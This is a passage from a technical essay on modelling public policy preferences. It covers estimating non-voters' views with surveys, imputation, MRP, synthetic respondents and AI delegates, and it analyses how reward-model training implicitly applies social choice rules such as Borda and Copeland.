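The parties' shares become much more equal because each party gets credit for everyone who shares its position, including people who vote for its rivals. Tangian (2019) writes in *Combining the third vote with traditional elections* that each statement has only two large camps, and small parties belong to them as fully as large ones. The SSW, with about 76,000 votes, would have as many seats as the SPD, with more than 8 million.

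A stricter version counts only the part of a party's score above 50%, which gives the SSW and Die Linke 31% each and the AfD nothing. The Bundestag's average fit with the polls rises from 48% to 52% under the Third Vote and to 58% under the stricter version.

The result depends on who writes the questions. Tangian tried the method alongside student elections at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A committee supplied the questions in 2016, but even a neutral committee can pick questions that favour some parties. In 2017 the student parties proposed 94 questions, and an algorithm chose the 25 that best separated the parties. This makes it harder for an organiser to bias the list, though parties can still skew it by proposing many questions on their favourite subjects.

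In a policy model, weighting parties by their fit with public opinion is useful only for new questions that no poll covers. If the builder already knows what the public thinks about a statement, the model can give that answer directly, without using the parties. For a new question, the builder has to assume that parties which matched the public on past questions will match it again.

### Equal weights as a way to predict opinion

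Weights can also be chosen purely to predict survey results as accurately as possible. In September 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues compared three weightings in *Demographic Pluralism*. For each question and country, they divided the population into groups by age and gender and, where relevant, by education, religion and ethnicity. A language model wrote several viewpoints for each group. A model then predicted how a person with each viewpoint would answer, and the researchers averaged the predictions within each group.

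They combined the groups by weighting them by population, equally, or inversely (in proportion to 1 minus the group's population share). They compared the results with real surveys on 2,088 questions in 131 countries. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Model that predicted the answers | By population | Equal | Inverse |
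|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights gave the smallest distance with all four models, but they reduced it by only 0.5–3%. The number of viewpoints mattered much more. In a test with Qwen2.5 on countries with detailed survey data, writing a single viewpoint per group increased the distance from 0.21 to 0.31.

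Ignoring the size of groups can improve a prediction about a whole population if the model is less accurate for larger groups. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with more weight, though they don't know why. Suppose that one group makes up 80% of the population and 60% of its members support a policy, but the model predicts 40%. In the remaining 20% of the population, support is 70%, and the model gets this right. Actual support is 62%. Weighting by population gives 46%. Equal weights give 55%, which is closer and on the correct side of one half, but only because they reduce the influence of the bad estimate.

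The population weights were rough because Wu and colleagues had separate figures for each trait and multiplied them as if the traits were unrelated. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 30% belongs to some religion, this method puts 6% of people in both groups, even if most of the religion's members are old. With more accurate figures, population weights might perform better against the alternatives.

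The inverse weights are almost the same as equal weights, so they hardly test what happens when small groups count for much more than large ones. With an average of about 32 groups per question and country, a group with 10% of the population gets a weight of about 2.9% and one with 1% gets about 3.2%. This explains why the results under inverse and equal weights differ by only about 0.0001.

Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting is not always the most accurate choice, nor is it a universal rule of fairness. They measured success by agreement with surveys of whole populations, in which a large group counts for more than a small one.

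## Estimating what non-voters want

A builder who gives non-voters any weight has to estimate what they want, because no ballot records it. A small error can change the result. In the invented electorate, a basic income has a majority if 16 of the 24 non-voters support it but not if 15 do. Researchers have studied non-voters' views for decades, mostly to learn whether higher turnout would change who wins elections.

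### How non-voters differ from voters

Estimates for Europe give little support to the Synthetic Party's idea of looking for non-voters' wishes at the political fringes. Bol and Giani (2019), in *It's a (coarsened exact) match!*, estimated how abstainers in 15 countries would have voted from the votes of people with the same traits. Higher turnout would have helped social democratic parties and substantially hurt extreme-left and green parties. This doesn't refute the idea, because the method can only assign abstainers to parties that some voter chose.

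Bernhagen and Marsh (2007), in *The partisan effects of low turnout*, estimated how non-voters would have voted at 28 elections in 25 countries and found that the effect of turnout depends on the party and the country. In the United States, the party that non-voters preferred changed within four years. For *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (2025), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed about 9,000 citizens and checked official records to see who had voted. Non-voters preferred Trump to Harris by 44% to 40% in 2024. In 2020 they had preferred Biden to Trump by 46% to 35%.

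Compulsory voting gives more direct evidence, because people who would otherwise stay at home cast real ballots. Fowler (2013) found in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* that its introduction in Australia raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. If the new voters were about a quarter of the total and nobody else changed their vote, support for Labor must have been 28 to 40 points higher among the new voters than among the rest.

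For a policy model, referendums are more useful than party votes. *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2016) found that compulsory voting in Switzerland raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 points. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) found that in Austria it raised turnout by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on election results or public spending. The Austrians who voted because of the law tended to have little interest in politics and no attachment to a party. The Australian and Swiss effects date from the first half of the twentieth century, when class predicted people's votes better than it does now, so a builder should expect smaller effects today.

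### Asking non-voters directly

The obvious method is to ask a random sample of adults whether they voted, then put the policy questions to those who didn't. Where the law allows, researchers check the answers about voting against official records. They then weight the non-voters who responded to match all non-voters on characteristics such as age and education. Asking about policy also has an advantage over the usual question of which party non-voters would have chosen, because they don't have to imagine having voted.

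Surveys undercount non-voters in two ways, according to Democratic Audit's *Have we all underestimated the severity of socioeconomic differences in electoral participation?* (2019). Some non-voters say they voted, and people who are likely to vote are also more likely to take part in surveys. Few people take part at all. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its US panel, a figure that counts everyone lost since the first invitation.

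Suppose a researcher invites 10,000 adults, of whom 2,400 did not vote. If 5% of voters and 2.5% of non-voters respond, the survey has 380 voters and 60 non-voters. Non-voters are then 14% of the sample instead of 24%, and if a quarter of them claim to have voted, the researcher can identify only 45. Even if the researcher could identify all 60, and two thirds of them favoured a policy, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 530 non-voters, which would require about 89,000 invitations.

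Online panels that anyone can join are cheaper, but they attract people who answer at random for the payment. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening them out. One was to keep only respondents found in the voter file, a database built from US registration records. This made the estimates worse because it also removed genuine respondents. People who have never registered are especially hard to find in such a file, so this screen is risky for a builder who wants to estimate non-voters' views.

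### Matching non-voters to voters

Imputation fills in what the survey didn't get. Bol and Giani used coarsened exact matching, which works as follows:

1. Choose traits that both voters and abstainers have reported, such as age, sex, education and income.
2. Coarsen them, for instance by turning exact ages into bands of 15 years.
3. Put everyone with the same combination of traits into one cell.
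4. In each cell, give the abstainers the same split of opinion as the voters. If 24 of 40 voters in a cell favour a policy, count 18 of its 30 abstainers as in favour.
5. Leave out abstainers whose cell contains no voters.

The last step leaves out people who resemble no voter rather than guessing what they want. This suits Bol and Giani's purpose, because some people don't vote even when voting is compulsory. In a policy model, however, leaving these people out gives them a weight of zero.

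Bernhagen and Marsh instead used multiple imputation, which produces an answer for everybody. A regression on the voters predicts each abstainer's probabilities, and the computer draws an answer at random from them. It repeats this to make *m* completed datasets, and the builder averages the results. If *W* is the average sampling variance within the datasets and *B* the variance between their results, the total variance is

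$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

For example, non-voters' support for a basic income might be 58%, 61%, 63%, 66% and 67% in five datasets, each with a standard error of 3 points. The average is 63%, just enough for a majority in the invented electorate. Here *W* is 9 and *B* is 13.5, so the standard error of the average is 5 points. Someone who filled in the blanks only once would report a standard error of 3 points, which understates the uncertainty.

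### Modelling opinion by cell

Exact matching soon runs out of people. Six age bands, four levels of education, two sexes and 16 regions make 768 cells, and a survey of 2,000 has fewer than three people in each. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, gets round this by estimating how much each trait matters across all cells. A simple version for the share $\theta_c$ of cell *c* that favours a policy is

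$$\log\frac{\theta_c}{1-\theta_c} = \beta + a_{\text{age}(c)} + a_{\text{education}(c)} + a_{\text{region}(c)}$$

The model treats the *a* terms for each trait as draws from a bell curve centred on zero. This pulls the estimate for a region with eight respondents strongly towards the average but barely changes the estimate for a region with 800.

The second step reweights the cells to the population. A census gives the number of adults in each cell, $N_c$, but doesn't record who voted. To estimate non-voters' opinion, the builder also needs each cell's turnout, $t_c$:

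$$p_{\text{non-voters}} = \frac{\sum_c N_c(1-t_c)\,\theta_c}{\sum_c N_c(1-t_c)}$$

The following example has a million adults in only two cells.

| Cell | Adults | Turnout | In favour | Voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older homeowners | 600,000 | 90% | 42% | 540,000 | 60,000 |
| Younger renters | 400,000 | 55% | 66% | 220,000 | 180,000 |

Estimated support is 49% among voters and 60% among non-voters. The calculation gives voters and non-voters in the same cell the same level of support, so the whole gap comes from renters' lower turnout.

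### When people abstain because of their views

Matching, multiple imputation and MRP, when they rely on voters' answers, all assume that a non-voter resembles a voter with the same traits *x*:

$$P(\text{favour} \mid x, \text{did not vote}) = P(\text{favour} \mid x, \text{voted})$$

Asking non-voters directly avoids this assumption but needs a similar one, that those who respond resemble those who refuse.

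Suppose 60 out of 100 younger renters favour a policy that no large party offers, and that supporters see little reason to vote, so only 40% of them do, compared with 70% of opponents. Then 24 supporters and 28 opponents vote, so 46% of voters support the policy. Of the 48 non-voters, 36 support it, or 75%, but imputing their views from the voters' would give 46%. A larger survey of voters wouldn't correct this error, because 46% is already the right figure for voters.

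If the founders of the Synthetic Party are right that people abstain because no party appeals to them, these methods fail on the policies that matter most. Some abstainers sign petitions, boycott products or campaign online, but don't vote because they feel that the political system doesn't represent them. If a method matches such a person to a voter of the same age and income, it assigns them the views of someone who finds the system acceptable.

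Adding attitudes to the list of traits reduces the problem. An abstainer who distrusts parliament is then assigned the opinions of voters who also distrust it, and any remaining difference between them must have another cause. But no census records trust in parliament, so abstainers' attitudes have to come from surveys that many of them refuse to answer.

### Reporting a range

Since nobody can check the assumption from voters' answers alone, a builder should show how the result depends on it. Suppose that 10 of the 24 non-voters in the invented electorate respond to a survey, and 7 of those 10 favour a basic income, as do 35 of the 76 voters.

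| Assumption about the 14 who did not respond | Non-voters in favour | All adults in favour |
|---|---|---|
| They could think anything | 7 to 21 | 42% to 56% |
| Within 20 points of those who responded | 14 to 19.6 | 49% to 54.6% |
| Within 10 points | 15.4 to 18.2 | 50.4% to 53.2% |
| The same | 16.8 | 51.8% |

The table shows a majority in favour unless those who didn't respond are at least 13 points less favourable than those who did. People who know the country can argue about whether a gap that large is likely. A policy model trained on the last row would answer "yes" without that condition. The table's ranges leave out sampling error, which a real survey would add.

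Sometimes no estimate is necessary. If turnout is *t* and a share *v* of voters favours a policy, support among all adults lies between $tv$ and $tv + 1 - t$. Non-voters therefore cannot overturn a majority when

$$v > \frac{1}{2t}$$

At Germany's 2025 turnout of 82.5%, the threshold is 60.6% of voters. A policy that 62% of German voters want therefore has majority support among all eligible citizens, whatever non-voters think, while one that fewer than 39.4% of voters want falls short even if every non-voter wants it. A builder can reserve the expensive surveys for questions in between. But the calculation requires voters' opinions, which the bundle rule often gets wrong.

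### Synthetic respondents

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a person with a given description would. The builder writes a description, or persona, for each kind of non-voter, asks the model the policy question once per persona, and averages the answers, weighted by group size. Researchers call a synthetic respondent a digital twin when its persona comes from detailed data about one real person. Synthetic respondents never refuse to answer, which makes them tempting for estimating what non-voters want.

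The Pew Research Center compared digital twins with its own surveys. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). If digital twins of non-voters exaggerated in the same way, a slight preference for a basic income among younger renters could look nearly unanimous.

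Other tests found the opposite error. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found errors of 6.6 points overall and 10.4 to 13.8 points within parties, with the groups pulled towards an even split. The three work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) can explain both findings. It compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others. A builder therefore can't fix the problem with a single correction.

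Ratto also tried giving every group the average answer of the whole survey. This very crude method was more accurate than the models' answers for specific groups. The models did worst on people with less education, low incomes or no work, and on racial and ethnic minorities. Many of these people are also less likely to vote, so synthetic respondents seem least reliable for many of the non-voters a builder would most like to use them for.

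*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) examined how the errors arise. The researchers built a persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, based on the respondent's characteristics and personal values. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each respondent, then compared the results with the respondent's own answers.

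| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the persona accounts for, as a share of all variation in people's answers | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of independent dimensions in the answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

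A person's profile explains about a fifth of the variation in real people's answers. It produces 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The models give roughly the typical answer for a profile, even though real people with that profile disagree with one another.

Running the same prompt again doesn't restore the disagreement, since it adds only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. The models also rely on a few cues, above all personal values. When the researchers withheld the most important attribute, the next most important one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Longer descriptions may not help much either. Across 19 studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.2 between people's answers and those of digital twins built from rich data about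 them.

Typical answers can reverse the result even when a builder needs only the group's total. Suppose the 24 non-voters have two profiles of 12 people each, and that 5 people with one profile and 11 with the other favour a basic income. Those 16 people bring support among all adults to 51%. A model that always gives the typical answer for a profile would count none of the first 12 and all of the second, so it would report only 12 non-voters in favour and support would fall to 47%. Real models are less extreme, but they err in the same direction. They are also poor at outliers, as Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab explains in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), and outliers can change other people's minds.

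The results are better on familiar questions. A synthetic poll that Morris and colleagues tested came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 on newer or less prominent subjects. Where real polls exist, a builder can simply use them. They were also the better guide to the 2026 US Senate elections: in 14 races, synthetic data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

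Adding "did not vote" to a persona doesn't solve the problem of people who abstain because of their views, because the model answers from what its training texts contain about non-voters, much of it presumably written by people who vote. Synthetic respondents can help test a questionnaire's wording before it goes to real non-voters, a use that Suchecki and Florès also recommend.

### AI delegates for absent voters

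Some researchers have gone further and let AI cast the missing votes. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used data from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund from a public budget. The 252 voters in the experiment had also filled in surveys about their background, politics and priorities.

The researchers identified three kinds of voter who might be likely to abstain: people with little political engagement, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. All of these people had voted. The researchers replaced some or all of one group's ballots with ballots from a language model given each person's profile, then checked whether the same projects still won. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen voters.

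Two rules for picking the winning projects gave different results. The usual "greedy" rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each person's share only on projects they voted for. Under equal shares, 94 delegates for the 126 voters with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original outcome than delegates for random voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Averaged over the three groups, equal shares and another proportional method recovered 7.5% more than the greedy rule.

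These gains are small when counted in projects. Replacing likely abstainers rather than random voters corrected the outcome for an average of 0.71 more projects under equal shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule. Equal shares is also very stable without any AI, because a cheap project needs few supporters. When 80% of the voters were missing, 84% of the winning projects still won.

The delegates were bad at representing individuals. On the actual Aarau ballots, the models' choices matched the person's in only about 6% of comparisons between projects, but the group's outcomes under the proportional rules matched about 70% of the time. A correct list of winners is therefore weak evidence that anyone's delegate voted as that person would have. An ordinary predictive model trained on the same traits did slightly better than the language models.

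Majumdar and colleagues had far more information than a builder normally has about non-voters. The models' agreement with people fell most when the researchers withheld people's stated project preferences, which someone who ignores both the vote and the survey never provides. They used delegates to replace absent voters only in Aarau. For US national elections, they tested whether models could predict a person's choice between two candidates, and the models agreed with people 84.5% of the time. They excluded people who abstain deliberately, who they think might not want a delegate, and did not test whether anyone would consent to having one.

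A delegate can also learn from a person's own past votes. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated a committee of 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, that chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each option had five features, such as cost or feasibility. The delegate estimated how much its voter cared about each feature, $\hat{w}$, and approved an option with features *x* when

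$$\hat{w} \cdot x \geq \hat{\tau}$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is a threshold that it also learned from that voter's earlier approvals.

The simulation used voting rules that give more influence to people who have often lost, and absence distorts these rules. Under one of them, a person who misses a round counts as dissatisfied and gains weight, so someone who returns after many absences has more influence than the people who kept turning up. Absence generally made influence less equal and lengthened the streaks of rounds in which a voter got nothing they approved of. With delegates, results were usually close to those of full turnout and stayed fairly stable until people missed more than half the rounds.

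These delegates had an easier task than they would with real voters. The simulated voters decided by adding up weighted features, with a little random noise, and the delegates used the same formula to predict their votes. The voters also missed rounds at random, so their absences did not depend on their views or the agenda. When voters were absent almost all the time, the delegates had too little to learn from and fairness declined. Such a delegate would have nothing to learn from if a citizen had never voted.

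## Rules for combining preferences, including the one hidden in training on human feedback

After a builder decides how much weight each person gets, even people with equal weight can rank policies differently, so the builder needs an aggregation rule to combine their rankings. Most rules choose the majority's preference when there are two options, but with three or more, different rules can produce different winners from the same complete and honest rankings.

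### One set of rankings, two winners

When all 100 adults of the invented country count equally, a basic income wins by 51 to 49. Now suppose the adults have three policies to choose from:

- A: a basic income for everyone
- B: a payment only for people on low incomes
- C: no change

The 51 supporters of a basic income rank A over B over C. The other 49 rank B over C over A.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
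|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison: beats every other policy head to head | yes | no | no | A |
| Borda: average share who prefer it to the other policies | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 | B |
| Worst-off group: lowest place that either group gives it | third | second | third | B |
| Slate of two: one policy for each half of the country | chosen | chosen | – | A and B |

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B has 49% support against A and 100% against C, which is no change. B's Borda score is the average of the two, 74.5%.

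Choosing A gives 51 people their first choice and 49 their last, while choosing B gives everyone their first or second. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) find it counterintuitive that Borda picks red in a similar case with five people and three colours, where three people put blue first. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Borda tends to select compromises because it rewards broad acceptability. Borda's critics object that this favours bland options over distinctive ones with strong support and strong opposition. A compromise may be a good answer from a model that speaks for a whole country, as long as nobody presents it as what most people put first.

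Under Borda, removing an option that nobody ranked first can change the winner. If the builder removes C from the list, A scores 0.51 and B 0.49, so A wins even though nobody has changed their mind. Whoever draws up the options can therefore influence the result, and in many AI systems a language model does this. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI representatives that deliberate for people, compares ten ways of reaching a group statement and sorts them by who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them.

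Voters can exploit the same property. If at least 48 of A's 51 supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops below 0.51 and A wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that people who compare answers to train an AI model can have this same incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority comparison doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose instead that 40 adults rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. This is a Condorcet cycle, like the one among the platforms in Ostrogorski's paradox. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever policy the model supports, a majority prefers a different one.

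The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind are unavoidable for a large class of rules. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Unless the rule simply copies one person's ranking, it can't meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a collective ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
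- It decides between two options only by how people rank those two.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback. The theorem limits the available rules, but some can still be better than others, and democratic aggregation is still possible. Borda violates the third condition, which is why removing C could change the order of A and B. Majority comparison satisfies that condition but yields no ranking when there is a cycle. Cycles don't arise if the options lie on a line, as payment amounts do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, pick an answer at random or return several answers.

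### The rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on human comparisons may never think about aggregation rules, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses in general as implicit aggregation rules. Mathematicians have identified the rule for the usual reward model as Borda.

Under the formula given earlier, known as Bradley–Terry, the usual reward model predicts that a person will prefer *y* to *z* with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training reduces the loss

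$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, with $y^+$ for the answer the person preferred and $y^-$ for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the scores that minimise this loss rank the answers by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments.

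The proof rests on what happens at the minimum, where changing any one score slightly no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative for the score of *y* to zero gives

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ over } z)$$

Here *z* runs over all the answers, and a comparison of *y* with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that *y* actually wins, which ranks the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. The left-hand side is the share the model predicts *y* will win, and it rises with *r*(*y*) in the same way for every answer. So an answer with a higher *r*(*y*) must also have a higher Borda score.

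For the 51 and 49 adults, the loss is lowest when A scores 0, B about 0.71 and C about −0.80.

| Comparison | Actual share | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predicted shares are wrong, but each policy's average is right. A's predicted shares, 33% and 69%, average 51%, which is exactly its Borda score. These are the results with unlimited data, so more data wouldn't correct the predictions. Giving each policy a single score can't fit all three actual shares. If A scores just above B, and B far above C, then A must also score far above C, but only 51% of people prefer A to C. Training on these scores then shifts the language model towards B over A, starting from the base model's balance between them.

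Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid this. In the analysis by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025), direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as ordinary reward training. Van Mulders and colleagues used this method for their Flemish party models, but each model learned from one party's manifesto, so there was little disagreement for the rule to settle. A builder who pooled comparisons from all the parties' voters would be combining them by the Borda rule.

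The people who compare the answers are in effect the voters, and someone who judges twice as many pairs has twice the weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary training sets these weights implicitly through who joins the pool of people comparing answers.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms a few. No training method can fully solve this using comparisons alone. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*,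 proved that even with two people, two answers and unlimited comparisons, the scores any method produces can be arbitrarily far from the average of the two people's true scores.

### Majority labels and near-duplicate answers

Many developers alter the comparisons before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers, keep the winner as the label and treat disagreement as noise. In the example, the training data would then contain only "A over B", "A over C" and "B over C", and A would rank first.

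This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win. A step that looks like data cleaning has changed the model's position from B to A. The Copeland rule always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists, but it treats a 51 to 49 majority the same as a unanimous vote. In the cycle described above, each policy wins one vote, so all three tie.

If the builder keeps the raw comparisons, the number of versions of each answer can change which answer wins. Suppose that 70 adults rank A over B over C and 30 rank B over C over A. A wins with a Borda score of 0.70 to B's 0.65. If someone then adds a second wording of C, the least popular policy ("no change"), A still scores 0.70, but B rises to 0.77 and wins because it now has two unanimous victories instead of one.

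Such duplicates are common when a language model writes the candidate answers, because it tends to reword the same few ideas. A builder can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two wordings of "no change" then share roughly the weight of one. If A, B and C each represent an equally large part of the space, the scores return to 0.70 and 0.65, and A wins again.

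With these weights, adding a near-duplicate can change the learned scores only slightly. The proof assumes that people feel almost the same about answers that are close together, so the builder needs a good measure of closeness. A measure based on shared words could treat "raise the benefit" and "do not raise the benefit" as close. Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, using language models to write and judge the answers. Adding near-duplicates affected ordinary training significantly more than the weighted version. It is not yet known how well the method works with real people and thousands of political questions.

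### Sparse data and limited reward models

The Borda theorem assumes that the builder knows what share of people prefers each answer to every other, and that each answer can be scored independently of the others. Neither is true in practice. In Gudiño and colleagues' experiment, each Brazilian volunteer judged only a tiny share of the pairs, even though the list of proposals was fixed, and nobody can list all the answers a language model might give.

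A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using one set of parameters for all answers. Changing the parameters to raise one answer's score also changes other scores. As a result, the model can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers to it, which the Borda count never does.

An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with just one citizen. Each policy has two scores, one for how generous it is and one for how simple it is, both compared with today's benefits. The citizen values a policy at its simplicity score plus half its generosity score.

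| Policy | Generosity | Simplicity | Value to the citizen | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slightly smaller, simpler benefit | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model also multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, but the squares of its two weights must sum to 1. Training puts almost all the weight on generosity, because two of the three comparisons differ mainly in generosity and widening the margin in those two lowers the loss most. The model therefore ranks "no change" above the simpler benefit, although the only citizen it learned from prefers the simpler benefit. Weights in the same proportions as the citizen's would have ranked all three policies correctly.

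With several citizens, disagreements have a similar effect to an explicit limit on the weights, because a wide margin in one person's favour is a large error for someone who disagrees. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that linear reward models of this kind can violate unanimous preferences under a wide range of losses. They can also miss a consistent majority ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the linear model in the counterexample could represent the majority ranking, but training didn't select it.

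More flexible reward models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy found unanimity failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that, under suitable assumptions, linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the options in each pair differ by the same amount. A builder can try to approximate these conditions by choosing which pairs to show people, but even then the model can miss the majority ranking.

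These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Hundreds of people rarely all agree on anything, so the practical risk may be small for a model trained on citizens' comparisons. The risk is larger for a model that combines six party platforms, which may all support the same policy. A builder can check directly whether the trained model still supports that policy.

### Protecting the worst-off group

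A builder who dislikes Borda's hidden compromises can openly choose another rule, such as making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the example, this rule selects B, because one group ranks A last, the other ranks C last, and neither ranks B lower than second.

The rule guarantees that the model doesn't sacrifice a minority to please everyone else, but it can give that minority a veto. If just one of the 100 adults ranked B last, every policy would be somebody's last choice, and the rule could not pick one from the rankings alone. Builders can avoid this by applying the rule to large groups instead of individuals, but then someone has to define the groups.

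Treating everyone's second place as equally good is also a strong assumption. If the 49 barely mind a basic income while the 51 would hate a payment restricted to the poor, A might protect the worst-off better. The builder therefore needs to know how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't reveal this. If each of two answers wins half the comparisons, everyone might be indifferent, or half the population might strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

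Wojtowicz and colleagues study a more flexible version, in which the builder maximises average benefit but sets a floor below which nobody may fall. A person's benefit is how much better the model's choices are for them than random choices. The worst-off rule corresponds to the highest floor that is possible for everyone at once. Mathematically, a floor works by changing the weights: if person *n* starts with weight $w_n$, the solution maximises

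$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\, U_n$$

where $U_n$ is the person's benefit and $\eta_n$ is extra weight, which is above zero only for people whose floor would otherwise be broken. A builder who begins with one person, one vote therefore ends up giving some people more than one.

The researchers calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Both maximising average benefit and ordinary training left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Setting a floor on each person's benefit prevented this, but raising the floor lowered the average. Most of that loss was due to a small number of people with unusual preferences. The calculations describe each person's preferences with 15 features of the answers, so their estimate of the trade-off is reliable only as far as those features capture what people care about.

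Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that needs no information about who belongs to which group. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one, and a wide range indicates disagreement. They trained it on comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of the predicted range as the score reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment combined two criteria rather than the preferences of different groups of citizens, but a builder could use the same method to find policy questions that divide the constituency.

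### Training directly on pairwise preferences

Nash learning from human feedback uses pairwise preferences directly instead of giving each answer a single score. Its goal is a way of answering that no alternative beats. In practice, the language model trains against versions of itself, and a model of people's preferences determines which answer wins.

For one question with a fixed list of answers, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. This is a set of probabilities *p* such that, for every answer *z*,

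$$\sum_y p(y)\,\big[P(y \text{ over } z) - P(z \text{ over } y)\big] \ge 0$$

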